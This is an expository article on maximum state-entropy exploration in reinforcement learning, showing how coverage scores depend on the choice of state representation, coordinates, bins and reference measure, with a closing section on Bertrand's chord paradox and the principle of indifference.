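# Representation dependence of state-coverage objectives

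## What state coverage is and why it is read as a measure of options

State coverage is the extent to which an agent visits the different states its environment can be in. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. Usually a designer sets a task and gives the agent a numerical reward for progress on it. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained agents with no task except to visit as many different states as evenly as possible. They score the result by its entropy, a measure of evenness from information theory. The score depends on which situations count as different states. Someone must decide this before training starts, and people decide it in very different ways.

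### States, policies and bits

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a definition in which the agent observes the state, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on that state and the action. A state therefore includes everything about the environment at one moment that affects its future. An observation is what the agent receives from its sensors, which may omit part of the state or add detail that does not affect what happens next. For example, a camera image of a room is usually an observation rather than a full state, because it does not show what is behind a closed door.

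A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. The policy's visitation distribution is the share of time the agent spends in each state when following it. Some authors give early steps more weight when calculating these shares, others take a plain average over a run of fixed length, and others use the values the shares converge to in the long run.

Shannon entropy condenses the visitation distribution into one number. With d(s) for the share of time in state s,

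H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s),

where the sum runs over all states and the unit is the bit. For four states:

- shares of ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ give 4 × (¼ × 2) = 2 bits;
- shares of ½, ¼, ⅛, ⅛ give ½ + ½ + ⅜ + ⅜ = 1.75 bits.

An agent that never leaves one state scores zero. With N states, the highest possible score is log₂ N, which the agent gets by dividing its time equally among them. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts the score back into a number of states, which is 4 in the first line of the example and about 3.4 in the second.

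*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (Jain, Lehnert and colleagues, 2023) illustrates good coverage with a four-by-four grid. The agent starts in a corner and moves up, down, left or right. A route that visits each of the sixteen cells once has an entropy of 4 bits, the maximum. A route of the same length that visits one cell twice and misses another has an entropy of 3.875 bits.

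An agent's entropy score depends on whether it is computed for one run or for the average of many. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough steps to visit both. If the agent can act only on its current position, its best policy is to pick a side at random each time it is in the middle. In some runs it visits the left room twice and never the right, which lowers the entropy of those runs by about one bit. Over many runs the visits even out, so the averaged visits have maximum entropy. An agent with memory would visit one room and then the other in every run. Most of the literature optimizes the entropy of the average, and Mutti and colleagues show that memory gives no advantage there.

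### The objective and the reason for it

In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), Hazan, Kakade and colleagues gave the objective its standard form, which is to find the policy whose visitation distribution has the highest entropy. They started by asking how to understand "what is even possible" in an environment without reward.

Entropy cannot serve directly as a reward, because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent already goes there. Hazan and colleagues therefore train policies in rounds. They start with an arbitrary policy, estimate how often it visits each state, and set a temporary reward that is high for rarely visited states. They then use an ordinary reinforcement-learning method to train a second policy on that reward, and combine the two policies in a mixture. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and follows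 it throughout. The next round begins with a new estimate of how often the mixture visits each state. Hazan and colleagues prove that the entropy of the mixture's state visits can get arbitrarily close to the maximum, provided that the training method and the estimates are accurate enough.

People want an agent to visit states evenly mostly because they will later give it tasks. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning one exploration policy and reusing it for many tasks, so that the agent need not learn to explore again for each. The policy is trained to match its state visits to a target distribution that expresses beliefs about the coming tasks. A roboticist, for example, might give dangerous states little weight. Without such beliefs, the target is uniform and the objective reduces to maximizing state entropy. Mutti and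 colleagues add that coverage helps when rewards are sparse and the agent gets no signal until it happens upon the goal, because a policy that visits every state will eventually reach it.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) makes the argument precise. In the first phase, the agent gathers data without any reward. In the second, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the recorded data alone. Any state the agent neglected in the first phase might turn out to be where the reward lies. The agent can ignore a state only if even the best policy for reaching it almost never succeeds, say once in a million attempts, because such a state adds almost nothing to any policy's expected reward. The goal is to visit each remaining state in proportion to the highest probability with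 which any policy could reach it. The paper's algorithm achieves this up to a factor that grows with the number of states, actions and steps, and the same data then suffice for every reward function. The number of practice runs needed grows with the square of the number of states, whereas with a known reward it would grow only in proportion to the number of states.

This aim differs slightly from evenness, since hard-to-reach states get fewer visits. But Jin and colleagues note that an exact maximizer of Hazan and colleagues' entropy has a similar coverage property, and that an approximate maximizer does too if its error shrinks as the number of states grows.

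The rationale is good, but the guarantee holds only for rewards that are functions of the listed states and actions. If two situations share one entry in the list, the proof does not cover later tasks that depend on the difference between them.

Recent work uses this objective. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, maximize the entropy of the long-run distribution over state-action pairs. They compute the policy iteratively from the transition probabilities, without running the agent to count its visits, and test the method on small grids. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, pretrain agents to spread their time over the reachable states before they learn sparse-reward tasks, including navigation from pixels. Their score is related to Shannon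 entropy but penalizes time spent in similar states, with similarity measured by a neural network trained during the process. They note that the policy therefore aims for a uniform distribution over the network's representations, which may not be uniform over the raw observations.

### Visited, reachable, and open to choice

Coverage as described so far is a way for an agent to prepare, and it need not measure anything about the agent's position in the world. But people also read the same number as a measure of how much an agent can do. That reading conflates three things: the states an agent visits, the states it could reach, and its options, meaning whatever it could bring about if it chose.

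An agent is in a corridor with eight doors, each to a different room, and its coverage is measured as the entropy of the room in which it ends up. If it always takes the first door, it scores 0 bits. If the other seven doors are then locked, it still scores 0 bits, although it has lost seven of its eight options. The score depends on which rooms the agent's policy leads it to visit, whereas the rooms it could reach depend on the building and where the agent stands in it.

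Suppose a trapdoor replaces the doors and drops the agent into one of the eight rooms at random, with equal probability. The agent cannot control where it lands, but it visits all eight rooms equally often, so its score is 3 bits, the same as for an agent that chooses uniformly at random among eight unlocked doors.

Even in a deterministic environment, two agents can reach the same number of states but have different numbers of options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalize an agent's options as the set of all visitation distributions its possible policies could produce from its current state. In one of their examples, an agent on the left side of a small environment can stay where it is forever or alternate between its state and a neighbouring one. An agent on the right side can do the same, and it can also move to the neighbouring state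 and stay there. Each can reach two states, counting its own, but the left agent has two possible visitation distributions and the right agent has three. A coverage score depends only on the distribution that the agent's actual policy produces.

Coverage is read as a measure of options partly because of how the objective was introduced. On the slides for their conference talk, Hazan and colleagues motivate it with the question "What is the agent capable of?" and report that their agent visits all reachable states within a few rounds. If so, the visited states show what the agent can reach, and it is natural to read the coverage score as a measure of how much that is.

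In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) explicitly define an agent's choice as the number of states it can reach within a certain number of steps. They want one agent to help another, the leader, without knowing the leader's goals, for instance by holding a door open, so they reward the helper for increasing the leader's choice. Counting reachable states is infeasible in a large environment, so they use the entropy of the leader's state that many steps ahead instead. This entropy is taken over states at one future moment, whereas the visitation distribution averages over a whole run. The substitution is justified because the entropy of a random quantity is never more than the logarithm of the number of values it can take, so a leader with 3 bits of entropy must have at least eight states within reach.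 As one would expect, the estimates on a small grid are higher on open floor and lowest in a dead end.

The second link is between reachable states and power. Franzmeyer and colleagues speculate that being able to reach many future states is one of the most general useful subgoals, which includes both survival and gathering resources. They cite Turner and colleagues in support, who define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that if the futures available after one action contain a relabelled copy of those available after another, then the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. Together, the two links imply that more entropy means more reachable states, and therefore more options and more power.

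Both links hold mathematically, but only under conditions. The inequality guarantees many reachable states when entropy is high, but low entropy doesn't imply few, since an agent that always picks the same door has low entropy even when it could pick others. Franzmeyer and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming a leader that favours better actions but never rules out worse ones. Training an agent to maximize entropy also reduces it, because the highest entropy any policy could attain depends on the environment and the starting point, not on how a particular agent behaves.

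The trapdoor problem is harder to remove. Franzmeyer and colleagues relate their entropy to empowerment, the largest amount of information an agent's actions can transmit to its later observations. If the leader's own policy supplies the actions, the two quantities are equal in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, the contribution of chance must be subtracted from the entropy. Turner and colleagues' theorem requires the larger set to contain a copy of the smaller one, which a higher count of states does not guarantee.

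### Who supplies the states

Every quantity above requires a set of distinct states. Shannon's formula sums over this set, the maximum score is the logarithm of its size, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' measure of choice counts its members. The set is uncontroversial on a four-by-four grid, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously, and a camera almost never delivers the same image twice. One can replace the sum with an integral, which gives differential entropy, or estimate evenness from the distances between neighbouring samples, but someone must then choose the units or the distance measure.

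The first experiments already had this difficulty. Hazan and colleagues tested two classic control problems, dividing the range of positions and velocities into a 10 by 9 grid for a car in a valley and an 8 by 8 grid for a pendulum. Because the pendulum's grid has 64 cells, its score cannot exceed 6 bits. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the full state has 29 numbers. They kept the two that give its location and compressed the other 27 into five by a random projection, which mixes them using randomly chosen weights. They then divided each location axis into 16 bins and each of the other five into 15, which makes about 194 million cells, and estimated the visits from 100,000 steps at a time. The policy that chose Ant's movements had access to all 29 numbers, but the estimate of its visits, and therefore its reward, used only the bins.

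These choices were sensible for a proof of concept, but others would have been too. Later work has distinguished states by raw pixels, by embeddings (vectors that a random or trained neural network computes to represent observations), by the number of steps between states, by language descriptions, and by hand-picked coordinates. The same behaviour can score high under one of these and low under another, which raises the question of which score, if any, measures how much the agent is able to do.

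## How merging, splitting and rescaling states change the entropy

Shannon's formula depends only on the share of time spent in each state, so renaming or reordering the states doesn't change the entropy. A robot that divides its time equally among four rooms scores 2 bits whether it logs the rooms by number or by door colour, provided no two doors share a colour.

Two representations of the same environment usually differ in more than the names of their states. A single state in one may correspond to several in the other. Merging those several states into one is called coarse-graining, and its effect on the entropy is easy to calculate.

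### The grouping identity

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced this entropy and is the source of the calculation. It listed three properties that a measure of choice or uncertainty should have. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities, and when outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. Third, if a choice is made in two stages, its measure should be the sum of the stages' measures, each weighted by how often that stage occurs. Shannon's example has three outcomes with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. A fair coin toss can decide between the first outcome and the other two, followed half the time by a choice between those two with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓. The first stage contributes 1 bit and the second contributes half of 0.92 bits, which gives the 1.46 bits of the original choice.

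Shannon proves that his formula is the only one with all three properties, apart from the choice of unit. So a coverage score that does not depend on grouping in this way must lack at least one of them.

To apply this to states, let S be the state in a detailed list and let f be the function that assigns each detailed state to its group in a shorter list. The share of time in a detailed state is the share of time in its group multiplied by that state's share within the group. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives

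H(S) = H(f(S)) + H(S | f(S)).

The last term is the conditional entropy, which is the average of the entropies within each group, weighted by the time the agent spends in that group. It is never negative, so merging states can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged.

Merging states can change the ranking of policies, because policies generally lose different amounts of entropy. The amount lost is the conditional entropy, which depends on where the agent spends its time. If every policy lost the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

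### Four rooms and two screens

A robot can move freely among four rooms, two on the left of a corridor and two on the right. Each right-hand room has a screen that shows one of eight pictures, chosen uniformly at random at each step. The pictures do not affect anything that happens later, so strictly they are not part of the state, but a system that records camera images will still count them as part of it.

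Described by position, the environment has 4 states. Described by position and picture, it has 2 + 2 × 8 = 18. Let r be the share of time the robot spends on the right, and suppose that it divides its time equally between the two rooms on each side. Its position entropy is then

H(r, 1 − r) + 1,

where the first term is the entropy of the choice between left and right and the 1 is for the choice between two rooms. The maximum is 2 bits, at r = ½. To include the pictures, the grouping identity adds 3 bits for the time on the right and nothing for the time on the left:

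H(r, 1 − r) + 1 + 3r.

Spending more time on the right now raises the last term but makes the split between the sides less even. The two effects balance when log₂(r/(1 − r)) = 3, which gives r = 8/9. The robot then spends 1/18 of its time in each of the 18 states, 16 of which are on the right.

| Share of time on the right | Entropy of position | Entropy of position and picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 bits | 3.5 bits |
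| 8/9 | about 1.50 bits | about 4.17 bits |

Each policy is optimal under one of the two descriptions and clearly the worse policy under the other. An agent trained on the longer list would neglect half the building while its score rose.

With k pictures instead of eight, the best share of time on the right is k/(k + 1). With a thousand pictures, the robot would spend about one step in a thousand in the left-hand rooms. In general, the best share for a group is proportional to 2 raised to the entropy within it, so it depends on how varied the pictures are. If each screen showed one picture nine tenths of the time and split the remaining tenth equally among the other seven, its entropy would be about 0.75 bits, and the robot would spend about 63% of its time on the right.

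The extra states need not be random. Suppose a mapmaker divides the floor of each right-hand room into eight tiles and leaves the left-hand rooms whole. If the robot can stand on any tile it likes, the numbers are exactly the same as for the screens, even though the robot chooses its tile and has no control over the picture. Experiments with random screens have put trained agents in much the same position. A screen in each of the four rooms, however, would add 3 bits to every policy's score and leave the best policy unchanged.

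A different entropy formula doesn't help here. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, use the Rényi entropy,

H_α(d) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ d(s)^α,

which approaches Shannon's as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the number of visited states as α approaches 0. They prefer a small α because Shannon entropy can stay high while the share of one state shrinks to almost nothing. For every α above zero, though, the maximum is still the even distribution over whatever list someone supplies, and in the example that again means 8/9 on the right.

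Their paper also includes a case where splitting states is clearly an improvement. Five states stand in a row. One action moves the agent to the next state, and the other returns it to the first state from any state. An agent that walks to the end of the row, returns and starts again has the highest state entropy, log₂ 5 or about 2.32 bits, because it spends a fifth of its time in each state. But it never turns back early, so if a later task rewards only returning from the second state, the recorded data will contain no example of that move.

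Zhang and colleagues therefore list every combination of state and action separately. By the grouping identity, this adds the entropy of the agent's actions within each state, which is zero for the agent that always walks to the end. With a policy that maximizes the Rényi entropy of the longer list at α = 0.5, 44 samples are enough on average to record every combination at least once. The longer list is better here because later rewards can depend on the action. The screens also lengthen the list, but the extra entries are useful only for later tasks that are about the pictures. Both changes raise the entropy, so it can't be used to decide which distinctions are worth making.

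### Continuous coordinates

If p(x) is the density of the agent's visits along a continuous coordinate x, meaning the share of time per unit of x, the differential entropy is

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

Some methods maximize this quantity. In *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020) train a policy to maximize the differential entropy of its state visits, averaged over a run of fixed length, so the results below apply directly to their objective.

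Suppose that someone describes the same behaviour in a new coordinate y = g(x), where g is smooth and invertible. A short interval of length dx in the old coordinate has length |g′(x)| dx in the new one. It still contains the same share of the agent's time, so the density there falls by the factor |g′(x)|. With several coordinates, the corresponding factor is |det J(x)|, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old. Hence

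p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and averaging over the agent's visits gives

h(Y) = h(X) + E[log |det J(X)|].

Shannon writes the same formula with a minus sign because he uses the Jacobian of the inverse transformation. The correction is an average over the states the agent visits, so it differs between policies. Time spent where the new coordinates stretch the space adds to the agent's entropy, and time spent where they compress it reduces the entropy.

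Rescaling a state variable can reverse the ranking of two policies by entropy. Let x be a robot's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and let y = x² be its kinetic energy as a fraction of the maximum. Policy A spreads its time evenly over speeds and policy B spreads it evenly over energies, so A has the higher entropy in x and B has the higher entropy in y. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

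Policy A has a uniform density of 1 over speed, so its entropy over speed is 0. The derivative of x² is 2x, so A's entropy over energy is 0 + ∫ ln(2x) dx = ln 2 − 1, or about −0.307. Policy B has a uniform density of 1 over energy, so its entropy over energy is 0. Its density over speed is 2x, which gives an entropy of −∫ 2x ln(2x) dx = ½ − ln 2, or about −0.193.

| | Entropy in speed (x) | Entropy in energy (y = x²) |
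|---|---|---|
| Policy A, even over speeds | 0 | −0.307 nats |
| Policy B, even over energies | −0.193 nats | 0 |

Entropy can be negative here because an even distribution over a range of length one has entropy zero, and anything more concentrated on that range has less. A has the higher entropy in the first column and B in the second, although the robot's behaviour is the same in both columns. An engineer could reasonably log either quantity.

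Any policy has the highest possible entropy in some coordinate. Let F(x) be the share of its time that the policy spends at or below x (its cumulative distribution function), and use u = F(x) as the coordinate. The slope of F at x is the policy's density p(x), so the density in u is p(x)/p(x) = 1. The policy is therefore uniform over the range from 0 to 1, which gives it the highest entropy possible there, zero. Any other policy, with density q in x, has entropy −∫ q log(q/p) dx in this coordinate, which is always below zero. For example, a robot that spends 99% of its time in the first metre of a hundred-metre corridor is optimal in coordinates that stretch this metre over 99% of the scale.

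The construction requires a policy that spends some time in every part of the corridor. If the policy never enters some stretch, F is flat there and merges the whole stretch into a single point. With several coordinates, the method works on one at a time, using each coordinate's distribution given the previous ones.

Switching between speed and energy as the coordinate is enough to reverse a ranking, and a neural network trained on the agent's own data also supplies coordinates that depend on where the agent has been. So although nobody would pick coordinates built from the policy they are about to evaluate, I think it is only partly right to dismiss the example as a trick.

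Linear changes are an exception. If Y = AX + b for a fixed invertible matrix A, the Jacobian is A everywhere, so every policy's entropy shifts by the same constant, log |det A|. Switching from metres to millimetres, for example, adds log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, per coordinate. The ranking of policies and the entropy differences between them stay the same, even if only one axis changes units.

That holds for the exact entropy, which nobody can observe. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli estimate it from the distance between each recorded state and its k-th nearest neighbour, since states lie far apart where the density is low. If one axis becomes a thousand times longer, the nearest neighbours will mostly be the states that are close along that axis, whatever their other coordinates. The estimate can then change by different amounts for different policies. It converges to the exact value as the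 number of samples grows, but the speed of convergence depends on the scaling.

### What bins do

Many researchers avoid the integral by dividing each coordinate into bins and counting visits. If the bins have width Δ and are narrow enough for the density to be nearly constant within each, the share of time in bin i is about p(xᵢ)Δ. Putting this into Shannon's formula gives

H ≈ −Σ p(xᵢ)Δ log[p(xᵢ)Δ] ≈ h(X) − log Δ.

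With several coordinates, Δ is the volume of a cell. Halving the bin width adds 1 bit of entropy per coordinate. A 16 by 16 grid for Hazan and colleagues' pendulum would raise the maximum score from 6 bits to 8, with no change in the pendulum. A coverage score in bits therefore means little unless the grid is known, and scores from different grids are not comparable.

When the bins are equal and narrow, the term −log Δ is the same for every policy, so binned entropy ranks policies in the same order as differential entropy and depends on the coordinates in the same way. With a hundred equal bins, the maximum entropy is 6.64 bits. If the bins divide speed, A scores 6.64 and B about 6.4. If they divide energy, B scores 6.64 and A about 6.2.

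The second set of bins is an unequal division of the speeds. The lowest energy bin covers all speeds up to a tenth of the maximum, while the highest covers only the top half of one per cent. In general, if the bin at x has width w(x), then

H ≈ h(X) − E[log w(X)],

and an agent gains by spending time where the bins are narrow. Choosing unequal bins has the same effect as choosing a nonlinear coordinate. Bins that each contain the same number of a policy's own samples are the extreme case. They are the binned version of the cumulative distribution function, and they give that policy the top score whatever it does.

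Both approximations fail for wide bins, which merge states, so an agent gains no entropy by running back and forth inside one bin. With very narrow bins, the number of steps limits the measured entropy, because a plain count of N steps cannot give more than log₂ N bits. Hazan and colleagues' grid for Ant would allow 27.5 bits, but a plain count of 100,000 steps gives at most 16.6. If the bins are so narrow that no two steps share one, every policy scores log₂ N, so they can't be ranked.

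### Entropy relative to a reference measure

Shannon knew that differential entropy depends on coordinates, and described it as a measure of randomness "relative to an assumed standard, namely the coordinate system chosen". This did not affect the quantities he needed, the information rate and the capacity of a channel, because each is a difference between two entropies, and a change of coordinates alters both by the same amount. Mutual information is invariant for the same reason. A coverage score is a single entropy, so the change does not cancel.

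The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, objected that the integral formula does not follow from any derivation, since Shannon's uniqueness theorem covers only discrete distributions. Jaynes starts from a discrete set of points and lets them become denser. Suppose there are n points, and let m(x) be the share of them per unit of x, so that neighbouring points near x are about 1/(n m(x)) apart. Using this spacing as the bin width w(x) in the formula for unequal bins gives

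H ≈ log n − ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx.

The term log n grows without limit, but it is the same for every policy, and Jaynes drops it. This leaves the entropy relative to m. The reference measure m is the weighting of the state space that defines what counts as uniform. If m integrates to 1, the relative entropy is −D(p‖m), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero when p equals m and positive otherwise, so an agent maximizes the relative entropy by matching its distribution of visits to m.

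A change of coordinates divides p and m by the same factor |det J|, so their ratio and the score stay the same. If m is uniform over speed, policy A scores 0 and policy B scores −0.193. If m is uniform over energy, A scores −0.307 and B scores 0. Both results are the same whether the scores are calculated in speed or in energy. People who agree on m will therefore agree on the ranking, but they still have to choose between speed and energy when they choose m.

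The same repair works for the screens if each left-hand room has a weight of ¼ and each combination of a right-hand room and a picture has a weight of 1/32, so that each right-hand room also totals ¼. Relative to these weights, the entropy of position and picture is H(r, 1 − r) − 1, which is highest when the robot spends half its time on each side. The full list of 18 states then gives the same best policy as the list of 4. This works because whoever set the weights already knew that the pictures should not count. Shannon's plain entropy also has a reference measure, which gives every entry in the list the same weight.

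Unless the problem itself supplies the discrete points, something else has to determine m, and Jaynes acknowledges that "the conclusions, evidently, will depend on which measure we adopt". He proposes deriving m from the symmetries of the problem. The same difficulty arises with Bertrand's chords, where the probability of drawing a long chord depends on what one means by drawing at random.

In physics, Jaynes uses maximum entropy to predict how often things will happen, and an experiment that contradicts the prediction shows that some fact about the system is missing. He writes that physicists knew by 1900 that Gibbs's statistical mechanics, which he reads as maximum entropy over classical phase volume, gave wrong values for heat capacities. The missing fact was that energies come in discrete levels. A coverage objective makes no such prediction. The agent distributes its visits according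 to m because its designer chose that objective, so its success is not evidence that m was a good choice.

Later tasks can supply such evidence if the designer knows something about them. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli justify their objective partly by a result that an even distribution over states minimizes the worst-case regret, roughly the largest possible shortfall, when the agent must later reach an unknown goal. Applying this to continuous states requires specifying how large each goal is. If each goal is a target speed with a fixed tolerance in metres per second, the agent should spread its time evenly over speeds, so that no target is much harder to hit by chance than the others. If the tolerance is fixed in joules, it should spread its time evenly over energies.

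### Objectives with explicit weights

In state marginal matching, the objective of Lee and colleagues, the target distribution serves as the reference measure. With ρ for the visitation distribution and p\* for the target, the policy should minimize D(ρ‖p\*), which is the same as maximizing

E[log p\*(s)] + H(ρ).

One can read this as a reward of log p\*(s) − log ρ(s) for each visit, which is positive for states the agent visits less often than the target prescribes. The first term alone would send the agent to the state with the largest p\*(s) and keep it there. In continuous spaces, both terms depend on the choice of coordinates, but changing coordinates shifts them by equal and opposite amounts, so the reward stays the same.

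The target can give some dimensions of the state more importance than others, and Lee and colleagues suggest that one might also learn it from data about human preferences. Without beliefs about the tasks, only the state entropy remains. This is straightforward for a fixed list of states. For continuous states, the objective again depends on the coordinates, because it no longer includes the first term, which cancelled the effect of changing coordinates on the entropy. A designer who states no target is still using one that gives an equal share of time to each unit of volume in whatever coordinates the software uses.

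There are practical reasons to avoid a stated target. Pratticò and colleagues point out that a uniform target may not exist on an unbounded space, may be expensive to estimate for high-dimensional observations, and may be impossible for any policy to achieve. They minimize a score without a target instead. For a finite list of N states in which no two are similar, this score is Σ d(s)², and they show that

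Σ (d(s) − 1/N)² = Σ d(s)² − 1/N.

The left-hand side is the squared distance from the uniform distribution. It differs from the paper's score only by a constant, so both have the same best policy. Leaving the target out of the formula simplifies the computation, but the agent still aims for an even distribution over the listed states. With learned representations, what counts as even depends on the choice of similarity function instead of the choice of list.

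In *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026) instead have the designer set a positive weight μ(s,a) for every state-action pair, reflecting how important or difficult the pair is to cover. A second parameter ρ (here a number of at least 1, not a distribution) determines how strongly the objective concentrates on pairs the agent has neglected. The marginal benefit of spending more time on a pair is (μ/d)^ρ, where d is the pair's current share of the agent's time.

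For ρ = 1, the objective amounts to minimizing D(μ‖d), with the weights scaled to add up to 1. This is the divergence of Lee and colleagues with the arguments exchanged. An agent that spreads its time evenly over 17 of 18 equally weighted states and never visits the last has a divergence of log₂(18/17), or 0.08 bits, under state marginal matching, but an infinite divergence under the version of Gu and colleagues. For ρ = 2, the objective is to minimize the average of μ/d, weighted by μ. As ρ grows without limit, only the worst-covered combination matters.

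If some policy can match the weights exactly, setting the marginal benefits equal shows that it is optimal for every value of ρ. So μ always affects the result, but ρ affects it only when the environment makes an exact match impossible. Every objective in the family depends on μ and d through their ratio, so splitting a state into eight equally frequent parts and giving each part an eighth of the original weight doesn't change the best policy.

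The algorithm of Gu and colleagues works in episodes that grow longer as training continues. At the start of each episode, it computes (μ/d)^ρ from the visits so far, finds the policy that collects the most of this quantity, and runs that policy until the episode ends. Gu and colleagues prove that the resulting visits approach the best achievable value. Their proof assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but they say the method extends to unknown ones.

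Weights can also be chosen for a purpose. For ρ = 2, Gu and colleagues show that setting μ² to the variance of the next state, Σ P(1 − P), minimizes the average error in estimating the transition probabilities. The agent then collects more data where outcomes are less predictable. This is a sound way to allocate samples, but it takes the list of states as given. In the building with the screens, if the states are only positions, every move has a certain result and the variance is zero everywhere. If the states also include the pictures, a move into a right-hand room has eight equally likely results and a variance of 7/8, while a move into a left-hand room still has zero variance. The agent would then spend nearly all its time entering the rooms with the screens to estimate how often each picture appears.

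## Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference

Philosophers of probability have long argued about how to assign probabilities to a known set of possible outcomes when there is no reason to expect one more than another, a problem much like the choice of a reference measure. The principle of indifference is to treat the outcomes as equally probable, so each of the six faces of a die gets a probability of 1/6. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921. An older name is the principle of insufficient reason.

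Like state entropy, the principle of indifference needs a list of alternatives before it can yield a number. The faces of a die are an obvious list, but a continuous quantity has no obvious list, and each of its exact values has probability zero. Shackel (2007) explains in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the principle then needs a collection of sets of outcomes and a measure of their size, so that sets of equal size can get equal probability. The principle doesn't supply this measure, which plays the same role as the reference measure m in Jaynes's limiting entropy.

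### Three probabilities for one chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known objection in his textbook *Calcul des probabilités* in 1889. Draw a chord of a circle at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? (Bertrand asked for the probability that it is shorter, but later writers turned the question round.) He gave three answers:

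- Fix one end of the chord and place a corner of the triangle there. The chord can leave this point at any angle between 0 and 180 degrees to the tangent, and the triangle's sides cut this range into three equal parts. The chord is longer than a side if it lies in the middle part. If all angles are equally probable, the answer is 1/3.
- Fix the chord's direction instead. Its midpoint then lies on the diameter at right angles to it, and the chord is longer than a side if the midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. If all positions along the diameter are equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
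- Pick the midpoint directly, since every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls in a concentric circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. If equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

Each answer applies the principle of indifference to a different quantity: an angle, a distance or an area. Bertrand concluded that none of the answers is false, none is exact, and the question is ill-posed.

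The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory makes the same point with simpler geometry. In the version in Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and someone asks for the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm. The answer seems to be 1/2, because 1 cm is half the maximum length. But a 1 cm side gives a face area of 1 cm², out of a maximum of 4 cm², which suggests 1/4. By volume, which goes up to 8 cm³, the answer is 1/8. Going from length to area is the same change of coordinate as going from speed to energy, which was enough to reverse the ranking of two policies.

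### Jaynes's symmetry argument

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argues that Bertrand's question has a unique answer. The question doesn't specify the circle's size, its position, or the direction from which it is viewed, so a definite answer cannot depend on any of these. Jaynes therefore applies indifference to whole problems rather than to events. Two people who face equivalent problems with the same information must assign the same probabilities. He imagines tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor, so that each straw that crosses the circle marks a chord.

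Let f be the probability density, per unit of area, of the chord's midpoint. Observers may face in any direction, so f can depend only on the distance r from the centre. To deal with size, Jaynes compares the circle with a smaller one inside it that has the same centre. Every straw that crosses the smaller circle also crosses the larger, so the distribution for one determines the distribution for the other. If the problem is the same at both sizes, the two distributions must also have the same form, and the only densities that meet both conditions are

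f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q),

where R is the radius of the circle and q can be any positive number. Under this density, the midpoint lies within half the radius with probability (1/2)^q. The answer 1/2 corresponds to q = 1 and the answer 1/4 to q = 2. Bertrand's calculation by angle is not in this family. If straws cross one circle at evenly distributed angles, they do not cross a smaller concentric circle in the same way.

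To determine q, Jaynes moves the circle slightly to one side. A straw can cross both the old circle and the new one, but the two chords have different midpoints. A region of midpoints in the old circle must have the same probability as the matching region in the new one, because the same falls of the straw produce both. This is possible only if q = 1, so the probability of a longer chord is 1/2.

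Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tested the prediction by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the predicted distribution very closely. As Jaynes explains, any other distribution would require the straws to fall differently on one circle than on another close by, and a person who cannot even be sure of hitting the circle has far too little control to cause that difference.

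The argument works for straws, but Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that it gives other answers for other ways of picking a chord, even though the symmetries are the same. Suppose someone throws darts at the floor, and each dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves, the dart hole stays where it is and becomes the midpoint of a different chord. Invariance then requires a uniform density, which gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

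Drory uses a spinner to support the answer 1/3. One spin at the centre picks a point on the circumference, and another spin at that point picks the direction of the chord. Both results are angles, so the size of the circle does not affect them. The problem does not specify which way the experimenter faces at either spin, and the only distribution unaffected by that choice is uniform in both angles. Drory also supports 1/3 with a pointed stick that stands upright at a random point on the circumference and then falls over. The stick picks a chord as directly as a straw does, which answers readers who may feel that darts and spinners pick points and that only straws pick chords.

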